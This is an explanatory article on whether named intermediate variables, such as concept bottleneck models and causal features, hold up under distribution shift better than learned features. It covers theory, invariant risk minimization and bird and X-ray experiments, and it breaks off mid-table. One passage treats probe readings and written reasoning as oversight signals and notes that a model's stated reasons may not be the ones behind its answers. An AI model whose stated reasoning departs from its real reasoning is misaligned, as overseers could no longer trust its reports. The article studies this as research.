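# Are human-interpretable intermediate variables more robust to distribution shift than learned features?

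## What is being compared, and what "robust" means

A human-interpretable intermediate variable is a quantity with an everyday or professional name that an AI system computes on the way from its input to its answer. For example, radiologists use knee X-rays to grade the severity of osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joints, and a neural network can do this in two ways. It can predict the grade directly from the pixels, or it can first estimate things a radiologist would recognise, such as whether there is a bone spur and how far the space between the bones has narrowed, and then compute the grade from those estimates alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built both kinds of system and found them about equally accurate on new images from the same collection.

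Both systems have an easier task when the test X-rays come from the same collection as the training X-rays. Suppose another hospital, with a different X-ray machine and older patients, installs both. Does the system that uses bone spurs as an intermediate step keep working better than the one that uses features nobody has named? The same question applies to bird photographs, hospital records, household robots and the readings people take from inside language models.

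Researchers call a named variable of this sort a concept. A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those concepts. It is compared with an end-to-end model, which maps the input directly to the answer. Training does not require the end-to-end model's internal features to match named concepts, though some may track bone spurs.

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept encoder g turns the input x into concept values, and a label predictor f turns those values into an answer, so the output is f(g(x)). In the knee system, g reduces an image to ten numbers and f receives only those ten. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can therefore type in the right value and see how the grade changes. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value while the model is in use is called a concept intervention.

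Developers can train the two parts separately or together, and the choice affects what the concept values mean. If they train f on the true concept values, the values stay closest to their human meaning. But in use, as *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains, f receives the encoder's noisy estimates, which differ from its training data. In joint training, developers adjust both parts at once to get the concepts and the final answer right. The number in the "bone spur" slot may then carry other information about severity, because that information makes the predicted grade more accurate. This is called leakage, which is information about the answer that reaches the label predictor without being part of the concepts' stated meaning. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats leakage as a reason to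 check the concept readings as well as the final predictions.

### Forms of the named variable

In a table of survey answers or hospital records, every column already has a name, such as age, education, or whether the person used to smoke. The values are already recorded, so there is no concept encoder. The comparison is between models that use a chosen few columns and models that use all of them. Nastl and Hardt (2024) made this comparison in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, choosing columns they judged to be causes of the outcome. This addresses the present question only indirectly, because both kinds of model use named columns.

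A robot can build a map of a room or estimate where each object is, and a planning program can then use that information to choose a movement. An end-to-end system instead computes motor commands directly from camera images.

Other named variables come from looking inside a network after training. Each layer turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed weighting of those numbers, and researchers look for directions whose weighted sum rises and falls with something they can name. They can train a probe, a small classifier, on the activations to detect a property they chose in advance. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then look at the inputs that activate a feature and try to name it.

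Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Each written step is a named variable of a looser kind.

In a bottleneck model, or a robot that plans only from its map, the answer has to pass through the named variable, but with probes and written reasoning it may not. A network would give the same answers without a probe, and the reasons a language model writes down need not be the ones that produced its answer. Koh and colleagues object that even when a probe recovers "the joint space is narrow" from the activations, it is hard to test whether that information affects the predicted grade. This difference matters for oversight signals, which are readings (probe scores, concept values, stated chains of reasoning) that people use to judge what an AI system is doing. An overseer needs these readings to stay true in new conditions, especially if the system's answers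 go wrong there.

### Interpretable, causal and invariant

Arguments about robustness often run these three properties together, and a variable can have any one of them without the others.

"Interpretable" has no single agreed meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) finds competing notions of the term and questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, treats it as a cluster of properties, including having few parts and letting a person work out a prediction by hand. A narrower definition is enough for a single intermediate variable, which is interpretable if people can say what it stands for and check whether its value is right in a given case.

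A variable is causal if changing it in the world would change the quantity that the system predicts. Variables that do this directly are the quantity's causal parents. Koh and colleagues give swelling as a hypothetical example of a concept that is not causal. Swelling might correlate strongly with arthritis and help to predict it, but inducing swelling in a patient's knee would not cause arthritis.

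A variable is invariant, over some stated range of conditions, if its relation to the answer stays the same across them.

In a comment on the web forum LessWrong, Alex Khripin gives a software example of a readable but bad rule: a hand-written tree detector that relies on green pixels. Anyone can understand the rule, but greenness does not make a thing a tree, and in a deciduous forest the link between them fails every autumn. The variable is therefore interpretable but neither causal nor invariant. Being able to read the rule still helps somewhat, because the owner knows in advance where not to use it. The example also shows how a label can mislead. If the programmer had called the variable "tree present" instead of "share of green pixels", the detector would work exactly as before, but the name would be false for half the year.

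A variable can also be causal without having an invariant link to the outcome, and vice versa. A doctor infers an illness from its symptoms, which are effects of the illness rather than causes, and *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model limited to causes would discard this information. A non-causal link may well hold everywhere anyone plans to use the model, even if not in every conceivable place. A variable that people reasonably regard as a cause can have an unstable link to the outcome because something unmeasured also affects the outcome and differs from place to place.

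Sankaran retells a medical case in which a clear variable was misleading. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reported on a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma, who had survived more often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the care that made the prediction true. Because the model was readable, the developers could find the link and remove it before anyone used the model.

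A feature can be invariant even if it has no name. For example, a network might learn a regularity in bone texture that no radiologist has a word for and that holds at every hospital.

### Kinds of shift, and where they strike

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. Data from the same conditions as the training data are called in-distribution, and all other data are called out-of-distribution.

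In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but P(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input, does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them. The inputs look different, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night.

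In conditional shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same features now go with a different answer. Many papers call this "concept shift", which is confusing here because it has nothing to do with concepts like bone spurs. Two people with the same age, schooling and occupation may earn different amounts in two regions, because wages also depend on variables missing from the table. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) says conditional shift is common in tables because of such missing variables. Covariate shift is more common with images, since people tend to label pictures consistently wherever the pictures come from. Statistical methods often assume covariate shift alone, but according to *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), real data often violate this assumption.

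A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the answer that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a training set in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The resulting model classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The paper also cites a skin-cancer classifier that associated rulers with malignancy because training photographs with a ruler more often showed malignant lesions.

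The wolf example is either covariate shift or conditional shift, depending on which variable one looks at. For the whole image, it is covariate shift, because the correct label for a husky in snow hasn't changed, but the training set had no such pictures. For the single feature "snowy background", it is conditional shift, because snow no longer goes with wolves. Much of the hope for named variables depends on this difference. If people pick variables whose link to the answer stays fixed, a shift that would break a model built on backgrounds might do little harm.

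That hope depends on both steps of the model still working after the shift. The first step, the concept encoder, can fail because a new X-ray machine changes how a bone spur looks in the image, even though the meaning of "bone spur" stays the same. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) analyses a version of this problem that can arise even before deployment, when developers train the concept encoder on different images from those in the task. The encoder can also rely on spurious correlations, for instance by predicting "bone spur" from a mark that one clinic prints on its films. When the encoder gets a concept wrong, the label predictor works from wrong inputs, even if its own rule is sound.

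The second step can fail even when every concept reading is correct, if the relation between concepts and answer changes. That relation can change little in the knee task, because radiologists base the grade on spurs and joint narrowing, but it can change a great deal in the pneumonia task. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes a further kind of failure, in which the list of concepts is incomplete. If a sign that matters at the new hospital is not on the list, no label predictor, however well trained, can get consistent answers from the listed concepts.

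### Three yardsticks

Claims that one system is "more robust" than another can rest on different measurements.

The simplest measure of robustness is accuracy after the shift. Medical studies often report AUC instead, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The pneumonia model had an AUC of 0.857, so it ranked about 86% of such pairs correctly even though it contained the asthma error.

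The next measure is the shift gap, which Nastl and Hardt compute as accuracy in the new setting minus accuracy in the training setting. A more negative gap means a larger drop in accuracy.

The last is whether the variable itself stays valid, for example whether a "bone spur" variable still represents bone spurs. Researchers can measure this by comparing the system's concept readings with those of human experts on out-of-distribution data.

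The invented figures below show how the three can disagree. The end-to-end model has no "bone spur" output, so its reading comes from a probe.

| | End-to-end model | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grades, training hospital | 92% | 84% |
| Correct grades, new hospital | 80% | 78% |
| Shift gap | −12 points | −6 points |
| Correct "bone spur" readings, training hospital | 85% (probe) | 93% |
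| Correct "bone spur" readings, new hospital | 82% (probe) | 70% |

The end-to-end model is slightly more accurate at the new hospital, but the bottleneck model loses only half as much accuracy, and its developers could truthfully advertise that. Yet the bottleneck model's bone-spur reading is now wrong in three cases out of ten, and a radiologist who trusts it will be misled more often than one who consults the probe. The model can still grade well, either because its other nine concepts compensate or because the bone-spur number still contains leaked information about severity even though it no longer tracks spurs.

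Accuracy after the shift matters most to a patient at the new hospital. The shift gap is more useful to someone who has test results from one site and wants to predict how the system will do at the next. However, a small gap is easy to get, because a system that guesses at random has a gap of zero. Validity matters most to anyone who corrects concepts by hand or uses them as oversight signals.

### Why opinions differ on the likely winner

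There are three arguments for named variables. First, a bottleneck of a few concepts is not meant to carry details such as the scanner's brightness or the clinic's markings, so predictions "should, in theory, become more invariant to inconsequential input changes", as Choi and colleagues put it. Second, concepts recur across categories. Many bird species have black wings, so an encoder for "black wings" trains on birds against many backgrounds and gains less from relying on any one background than a model that learns each species separately. Third, a two-part model is easier to repair. *Tree of Concepts* (2026), on clinical prediction, describes updating the label predictor as the links between concepts and outcomes change, while the meanings of the concepts stay fixed.

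Sceptics reply that the concept encoder is also a neural network that takes pixels as input, so it can learn the same shortcuts as the end-to-end model. They also distrust short lists of concepts. Machlanski and colleagues observe that a larger set of features is more likely to contain some stable ones, and a bottleneck discards every feature that people failed to name. This loss may matter more when the starting point is a foundation model, a network trained on vast and varied data whose features may already work in many settings. The size of the shift also matters, because if spurious features make a model much more accurate at first, a mild shift may not erase that advantage.

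Koh and colleagues wrote that whether the bottleneck models they introduced are more robust depends on the choice of concepts and on the shifts in question. They saw no reason to expect greater robustness from an arbitrary set of concepts.

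## What theory proves about which variables survive a shift

Koh and colleagues left open which concepts survive which shifts. Theorists have settled this for one family of cases. If a shift can change almost anything except how the target depends on its causes, a predictor that uses only those causes has the best worst-case guarantee. The proof doesn't require the causes to be interpretable. A concept bottleneck model gets the guarantee only if its concepts include those causes and its encoder still predicts them correctly after the shift.

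### The invariance assumption

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, each with a known altitude and average temperature. The stations' altitudes are distributed differently in the two countries, but altitude cools the air in the same way in both. A rule for predicting temperature from altitude, fitted in Austria, should therefore work about as well in Switzerland. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature is less safe, because the best guess at a cold station's altitude depends partly on how common high stations are in that country.

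The general form of this idea is the invariance assumption. If Y is the answer and PA is its causal parents, the assumption is that P(Y | PA), the probability of each answer given the values of all its parents, stays the same when other variables change. Researchers call such changes interventions, whether or not they are deliberate. For example, a hospital that starts to admit older patients has intervened on the patients' age.

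Whether a variable is a parent depends on what the model predicts. A bone spur need not cause osteoarthritis, but it is one cause of the grade a radiologist assigns.

The argument can also work with features that are not causes of Y. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) defines an invariant set as any set of features S for which P(Y | S) is the same in every setting. If S contains all the features, this is ordinary covariate shift. The causal parents of Y form an invariant set as long as no intervention touches Y itself, but other sets may qualify too.

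### The worst-case result

Imagine that a developer must choose a predictor f, and an adversary then chooses the new setting. The adversary may alter the data in any way that leaves P(Y | S) alone. The developer wants the f that minimises

max over settings Q of E_Q[(Y − f(X))²],

the largest mean squared error that the adversary can bring about. Researchers call such a choice minimax. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved that the average value of Y given S, with every other feature ignored, is a minimax predictor.

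The adversary can turn the other features into noise that carries no information about Y beyond what S provides. No predictor can then beat the one based on S, and a predictor that gives weight to the other features does worse. Changing those features doesn't affect the predictor based on S, because it ignores them.

Nastl and Hardt set out the version for causal parents, in which the new setting may involve arbitrarily large interventions on the features. The guarantee has these conditions:

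- The features include all the causal parents of the answer.
- No hidden variable affects both the features and the answer. Suppose income affects both diet and health, but nobody recorded income. Diet will then predict health differently in a town where people choose their meals and in a barracks where they don't.
- The mechanism that produces the answer stays the same. A new grading scale for knees would break this condition.

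Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, add that the training data do not determine what happens when the causes take values that never occurred in training. The developer then has to assume something about the shape of the relation, such as that it continues in a straight line. They also show that the causal predictor is still minimax despite a hidden variable if at least one of the possible shifts removes the dependence between that variable and the features, as the barracks does for income and diet.

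Zhang and colleagues proved a related result for images. They assume that the label depends only on "core" factors, such as the shape of the animal, while the image also depends on non-core factors, such as the background. A model that ignores the non-core factors and is optimal on its training data remains optimal in a new setting, as long as the core factors there also occurred in training. Most of the difficulty is in getting a model to ignore the background, which the wolf classifier from the snowy photographs failed to do.

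Developers can test whether a relation is the same across the settings they have data from, but they can only assume that it will hold in a setting they have never seen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that nobody can prove anything nontrivial about unseen settings without an assumption of this type.

### A worked example

Let X be a patient's exposure to some cause of a disease, Y the severity of the disease, and W the amount of treatment the hospital gives. All three average zero, and

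Y = X + U,  W = tY + V,

where X, U and V are independent and each has variance 1. The number t describes local practice. At the training hospital t = 1, so sicker patients get more treatment.

A predictor that uses only the cause predicts that Y equals X. Its error is U, so its mean squared error is 1 for every value of t.

A developer with access to both columns can do better at the training hospital. There W − X = U + V. Since U and V have the same variance, the best guess at U is half of W − X, and the best prediction of Y is X + (W − X)/2, which is (X + W)/2. If t then changes, the error of this rule is

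Y − (X + W)/2 = ((1 − t)/2)X + (1 − t/2)U − V/2,

and its mean squared error is (1 − t)²/4 + (1 − t/2)² + 1/4.

| t at the new hospital | Error using X alone | Error using (X + W)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 1 (as in training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0.38 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The two errors are equal when t² − 3t + 1 = 0, which gives t ≈ 0.38 or t ≈ 2.62. As t falls from 1, the link between severity and treatment must weaken by more than 60% before the causal predictor becomes more accurate. At t = 0.5, the causal predictor has the smaller shift gap because its error hasn't changed, but it is still less accurate. Nastl and Hardt ran similar simulations and also found that causal features did better only after a strong shift.

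The worst-case theorem is easy to check here. At t = 0, any rule of the form aX + bW has mean squared error (1 − a)² + 1 + b², which is never below 1. So if t = 0 is possible, no such rule can guarantee an error below 1. X alone guarantees an error of 1. If the developer knows that t will stay between 0.5 and 1.5, the theorem's worst case is too pessimistic, and (X + W)/2 has a lower error than X alone throughout that range. Christiansen and colleagues proved that, in general, a predictor tuned to a limited range of shifts can do worse than the causal one if the real shift falls outside that range.

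Most developers also care about the average case. Suppose t varies from hospital to hospital around a mean of 1 with variance s². The average error of (X + W)/2 is then 0.5 + s²/2, so the causal predictor has a lower average error only if s² is greater than 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a result of this form for a very similar model with several training settings. When the coefficient corresponding to t averages zero across settings, the invariant predictor is at least as good on average as one fitted to the pooled data. When that average is not zero, the invariant predictor is guaranteed to do better only if the settings differ enough.

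Later work has refined the worst-case result, but the trade-off remains. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) drops the assumption that relations are linear. The invariant predictor still minimises the worst-case error, but it may not be the best predictor for the setting that occurs. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) found a case in which using only some of the stable information gives a lower worst-case error than using all of it.

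### When the cause becomes hard to read

So far the new hospital has measured X perfectly. If its measurement instead contains new, independent noise of variance r, the causal predictor's error rises from 1 to 1 + r. The rule (X + W)/2 gives X only half the weight, so its error rises by only r/4. At t = 0, that rule's error was 1.5 and is now 1.5 + r/4, so the causal predictor has the larger error once r exceeds 2/3. This happens even though W is useless at t = 0, where treatment is unrelated to severity.

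When r reaches 1, the causal predictor has an error of 2, the same as guessing the average severity for every patient.

The relation between X and Y is as stable as the theorem requires, but that doesn't help if the model can no longer read X accurately. The theorem takes the variables as given. When a new scanner makes a bottleneck model's concept readings noisy, its label predictor has the same problem as the rule that gives X full weight. Shrinking the weight on X to 1/(1 + r) would reduce the error from 1.67 to 1.4 at r = 2/3, but choosing that weight requires knowing how much the readings have deteriorated.

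### Learning invariant features from several environments

With tabular data, a developer can search for an invariant set of features. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues predict Y from each possible group of features and test whether the prediction errors follow the same distribution in all the training settings. Among the groups that pass, they choose the one that predicts best, which may include variables that are not causes of Y. A method that selects only causes can omit useful predictors. For instance, if the training settings are all identical, the causal-discovery method of Peters and colleagues selects no features, because it cannot distinguish causes from other variables using those data.

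An image has no columns to search through. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization in 2019 as a way to learn invariant features from raw inputs. It needs training data from several environments, such as several hospitals, and a record of which case came from which. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the objective as a search for two things, a feature map Φ that turns inputs into features and a final classifier β that turns features into answers:

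minimise the average over environments e of R_e(Φ, β), subject to β being the best classifier on Φ in every environment,

where R_e is the error in environment e. In practice, developers replace the strict condition with a penalty that grows as β moves away from being optimal in each environment.

In the hospital example, the best weights on X and W are 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 1, but 0.8 and 0.4 at a second hospital with t = 0.5. No single β is best at both hospitals, so the condition rules out using X and W together as features. X alone meets the condition because its best weight is 1 at both hospitals.

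W alone also passes. Its best weight is 2t/(2t² + 1), which is 2/3 at both hospitals. Its mean squared errors are 0.67 and 1.33, which average to 1, the same as for X. The objective therefore does not favor the cause, X, over the treatment, W. At a later hospital with t = −1, the rule based on X still has an error of 1, but the rule based on W has an error of 6. A third training hospital with any other value of t would rule out W and leave only X.

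Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that this kind of problem is common. In their model, each case has some invariant features and d_e environmental features, whose link to the label varies between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, which rules out small samples as the cause. When the features are linear functions of the input, the method finds the right predictor if there are more than d_e environments. (The threshold differs from the one in the hospital example, which has a different form.) With d_e environments or fewer, the best solution to the objective generally relies on environmental features and has a lower training error than the invariant predictor the method was designed to find. Sometimes even a predictor that uses only environmental features beats the invariant one. An image can have many environmental features, but few medical datasets cover more than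 a handful of hospitals.

Their result for non-linear features is worse. They constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on nearly all the training data, but uses all features on inputs far from that data. When there are many environmental features, so little training data falls in the region where the predictor uses them that a developer would need exponentially many examples to notice. If the environmental links reverse in a new setting, the predictor can get almost every case wrong. The theorem shows that the training objective barely penalizes this predictor, not that training will find it.

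A developer could have caught the false invariance of W by comparing its errors at the two hospitals, 0.67 and 1.33. Some later variants of the method penalise such differences, but Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their failure cases to those variants. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the practical version of the method can miss invariances even in simple problems close to the ones that motivated it, and can then do worse than ordinary training. It is also very sensitive to which samples the developer has.

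*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) tries to identify the causal structure from the data instead of fixing one form of invariance in advance. It proves when this succeeds and bounds the out-of-distribution error. Results on real tabular data have been modest so far. In Nastl and Hardt's 16-task test, invariant risk minimization and similar methods typically did no better than standard models given causal features.

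### Limits on recovering causal variables from raw data

Causal representation learning, a more ambitious programme, tries to recover the causal variables themselves. This is impossible in general without labels or some variation in conditions.

Suppose an image depends on two hidden quantities, the size of a bone spur A and the brightness of the film B, which are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent and follow that bell curve, and they determine the image just as well. More data from this one source cannot distinguish the two descriptions. But a model that used (A + B)/√2 as its "spur" variable would give larger spur sizes whenever a clinic turned up the brightness. Schölkopf and colleagues point out more generally that infinitely many sets of hidden variables fit data from a single unchanging distribution equally well. The variables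 a method can recover depend on the shifts, interventions or other clues in the data.

Recent theorems establish how much variation is enough to recover hidden variables. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) considers data that are linear mixtures of the hidden variables, and its method needs at least as many environments as there are hidden variables. Even then, the method recovers the variables only up to a stated ambiguity, and the proof assumes unlimited data.

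*Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) requires far fewer environments. It proves that a base environment and two others are enough to find which variables cause which, for a broad class of non-linear relations. However, it starts from variables that have already been measured, so it doesn't address how to extract variables such as spurs from pixels. It also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, that the independent noise behind the variables can be recovered from their measured values, and that the noise behind every variable changes between environments. Its experiments use synthetic data.

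Recovering the variables doesn't settle what happens in a new setting either. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, study models in which an attribute, such as the hospital, sets the distribution of some hidden variables, which then generate the data. (They call the hidden variables concepts, though nobody need have a name for them.) Take two models that both fit every hospital seen so far. Under the paper's conditions, some transformation τ of the hidden variables converts one model into the other. For each hospital a, define the attribute potential as

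log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀),

which measures how much more common each value c is at hospital a than at a reference hospital a₀. Yi and colleagues proved that the two models agree about an unseen hospital exactly when τ also matches up their potentials for that hospital. Otherwise both models fit all the existing data perfectly and make different predictions about the new place.

Labels remove much of this difficulty for a concept bottleneck model. Radiologists have marked which training images contain spurs, so the encoder doesn't have to learn to detect spurs without labels. But the labels cover only those images, so two encoders can give the same outputs on all of them and still differ on images from a new scanner.

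### The hope that few things change at once

Guarantees against an adversary matter less if real shifts are usually limited. Schölkopf and colleagues propose that they are, in what they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Any set of variables with a known causal structure has a joint distribution that splits into one factor per variable:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA₁) × … × P(Xₙ | PAₙ).

Each factor describes the mechanism that produces one variable from its parents. The hypothesis is that small changes in the distribution usually affect only a few of these factors.

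How much changes in a shift depends on how the data are described. In the paper's illustration, a finger moves and an object falls, which changes many pixels but few causal variables. In the hospital example, a change in treatment policy alters only one factor, P(W | Y). An analyst who ignored the causal order and described the same data with P(W) and P(Y | W) would see both change.

If the hypothesis is right, a system built from causal modules should be easy to repair after a shift, because most of its modules still work. Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues tested this in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022), using artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables. They trained a small network to predict each variable, with some models using only the variable's causal parents and others using its effects or all the other variables. They then intervened on one variable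 at a time. With little training data, the models restricted to causal parents predicted best after the intervention and adapted fastest, and their advantage was greater when each variable had few links to others. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers supplied the causal variables directly and there was no hidden confounding.

Other researchers use the hypothesis to find causal structure. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, give a score that favours causal structures under which few mechanisms have changed between datasets. They prove that it identifies the full structure with high probability if the hypothesis holds. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which deals with social surveys, encodes the hypothesis as a prior belief that any given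 mechanism is unlikely to shift. Both papers assume sparse shifts, so neither result is evidence that real shifts are sparse.

A sparse shift can still be severe. The extra noise in the measurement of X was a single change, but it was enough to eliminate the causal predictor's lead. A single change to the mechanism that generates Y would violate the invariance assumption.

### Error bounds, and what a bottleneck gains

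Some theorems bound the error of any predictor, causal or not, after a shift. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, derive a bound that depends on the amounts of covariate shift and conditional shift, and show how to estimate both from samples. They found that earlier bounds become loose when the new data fall outside the region covered by the training data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives a newer, similar bound and compares it with older ones, some of which left conditional shift inside a catch-all "joint error" term. These bounds don't depend on whether variables have names, but a developer could in principle use such estimates to check whether a set of concepts has shifted less than a network's unnamed features.

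Koh and colleagues do have a formula that favours bottlenecks, in a simple linear setting. The input consists of d normally distributed numbers. There are k concepts, each a linear function of the input plus noise of variance σ_C², and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². They compare a bottleneck made of two separately fitted regressions, from input to concepts and from concepts to answer, with one regression straight from input to answer. The quantity of interest is the excess error, meaning the error that comes from having limited training data, over and above the noise that nobody can predict. As the number of training cases grows,

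(excess error of bottleneck) / (excess error of direct model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

The direct regression estimates d weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise. The bottleneck estimates only k weights from the noisy answers, though it still has to learn each concept from all d inputs. With 100 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bottleneck's excess error is at most 0.18 times that of the direct regression. If the concepts are much noisier than the answer, with σ_C² = 10, the limit rises to 0.92 and the bottleneck helps little.

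This result is about sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from a given amount of data. It doesn't address distribution shift, because it assumes that training and test cases come from the same distribution. With enough data, both models in this setting learn the same linear function of the input, so they would make the same predictions at any new hospital. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) contains a bound for non-linear bottlenecks trained with an added information penalty. This bound also assumes that cases are drawn independently from one population, so it gives no guarantee if the population changes.

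## Image experiments with a planted shift

These error bounds don't cover shifts, so evidence on how bottlenecks handle them has to come from experiments. Results are easiest to interpret when the researchers plant the shift themselves. They pick a nuisance, something that varies between images but has no bearing on the right answer, such as the background of a photograph or the hospital that took an X-ray. They correlate the nuisance with the label in the training images, then change or reverse the correlation in the test images. If every training image of one disease came from Barcelona and every image of another came from Vienna, a model could learn to recognise the hospital, and it would then fail on test images in which the hospitals had swapped diseases.

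Because the researchers know what they changed, they can attribute a fall in accuracy to that change. They can also compare models that differ in one ingredient to find which ingredient prevents the fall. These experiments do not show how often real datasets contain such correlations, or how often those correlations stop holding. The researchers choose how strong the correlation is, and some make it perfect, which is the hardest case for a model that takes shortcuts.

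### Birds on swapped backgrounds

Koh and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2020. They started with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, as the concepts. To make the TravelingBirds dataset, they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each species had its own kind of place, so black-billed cuckoos, for example, always appeared on forest paths. For the test, they shuffled the pairing, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops.

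| Model | Error, backgrounds shuffled | Error, original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 0.627 | 0.175 |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.482 | 0.199 |
| Bottleneck, label predictor trained on predicted concepts | 0.496 | 0.243 |
| Bottleneck, label predictor trained on true concepts | 0.482 | 0.240 |

With the backgrounds shuffled, the bottleneck models misidentified 13 to 15 fewer birds per hundred than the end-to-end model, but they still got nearly half wrong. On the original photographs, they misidentified 2 to 7 more per hundred than the end-to-end model. The difference between the two columns doesn't measure the shift gap, because the models in the first column were trained on the pasted images.

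Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to the concepts that species share, since birds with black wings appear against many kinds of background. The concept encoder could still use the background as a shortcut. The researchers gave every bird of a species the same attribute values, so in training the background determines both the species and the wing colour. To use this shortcut, the encoder would have to learn all the backgrounds on which black-winged species appear, and learning what a black wing looks like is probably easier. The encoders may have learned some of these backgrounds anyway, since their attribute errors were about twice as high as on the original photographs.

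Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment. They expect a benefit when the nuisance is tied more closely to the label than to the concepts, so they warn that an arbitrary set of concepts may not provide one. If all the black-winged species had appeared on forest paths, the encoder for black wings could have learned the same shortcut as the end-to-end model.

The TravelingBirds comparison also leaves out a useful control, a model trained to predict the attributes as a side task without having to base its answer on them. This model had the lowest error of all on the original photographs, 0.162. Without it, the comparison can't separate the effect of the bottleneck from the effect of the extra attribute labels.

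### X-rays and skin images with reversed ties

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) included more controls in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*. They built KnoBo, a concept bottleneck model for medical images, in three steps.

1. **The concept list.** The system searches 5.5 million medical articles for the names of the diagnoses and passes what it finds to the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 turns the passages into yes-or-no questions about an image, such as "Is there lung opacity?", which may not contain the name of the diagnosis. Each new question becomes a search query in turn. The researchers aimed for 200 concepts and kept the 150 that they could detect most accurately.
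2. **The concept encoders.** These train on a separate collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. For each concept, a language model reads 2,000 reports and marks whether each one implies the concept. A simple classifier then learns to predict those marks from image features that a frozen network computes. (A frozen network is one whose weights no longer change.) The researchers had no skin images with reports, so they had an AI model write captions for 56,590 of them.
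3. **The label predictor.** This is a weighted sum of the concept values. A language model states in advance whether each concept should count for or against each diagnosis, which gives a sign s of +1 or −1 for every weight w. Training adds a penalty equal to the average of |tanh(w) − s|, where tanh squeezes w into the range from −1 to 1. A weight with the wrong sign therefore costs more.

Only the third step uses the images in which the researchers planted a tie. The concept encoders never see them.

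Yang and colleagues made ten such datasets, five of X-rays and five of skin images, and called them confounded. Each has two classes. For X-rays, the nuisance was the patient's sex, age, race or position (standing or lying down), or which of two public collections the image came from. For skin images, it was sex, age, skin colour, body part or hospital. In training, all images of one class came from one group, and all images of the other class came from the other group. In the test set, the groups were swapped. The test set had equal numbers of each class, so guessing would score 50%.

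The table gives the average accuracy of KnoBo and five of the comparison models. The last column for each type of image covers five other datasets with no planted tie, some with more than two classes.

| Model | X-ray, same tie | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, no planted tie | Skin, same tie | Skin, reversed | Skin, no planted tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
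| Linear classifier on frozen network | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Network tuned on concept labels, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
| Concepts plus unnamed features (PCBM-h) | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| Concepts chosen using the confounded images (LaBo) | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
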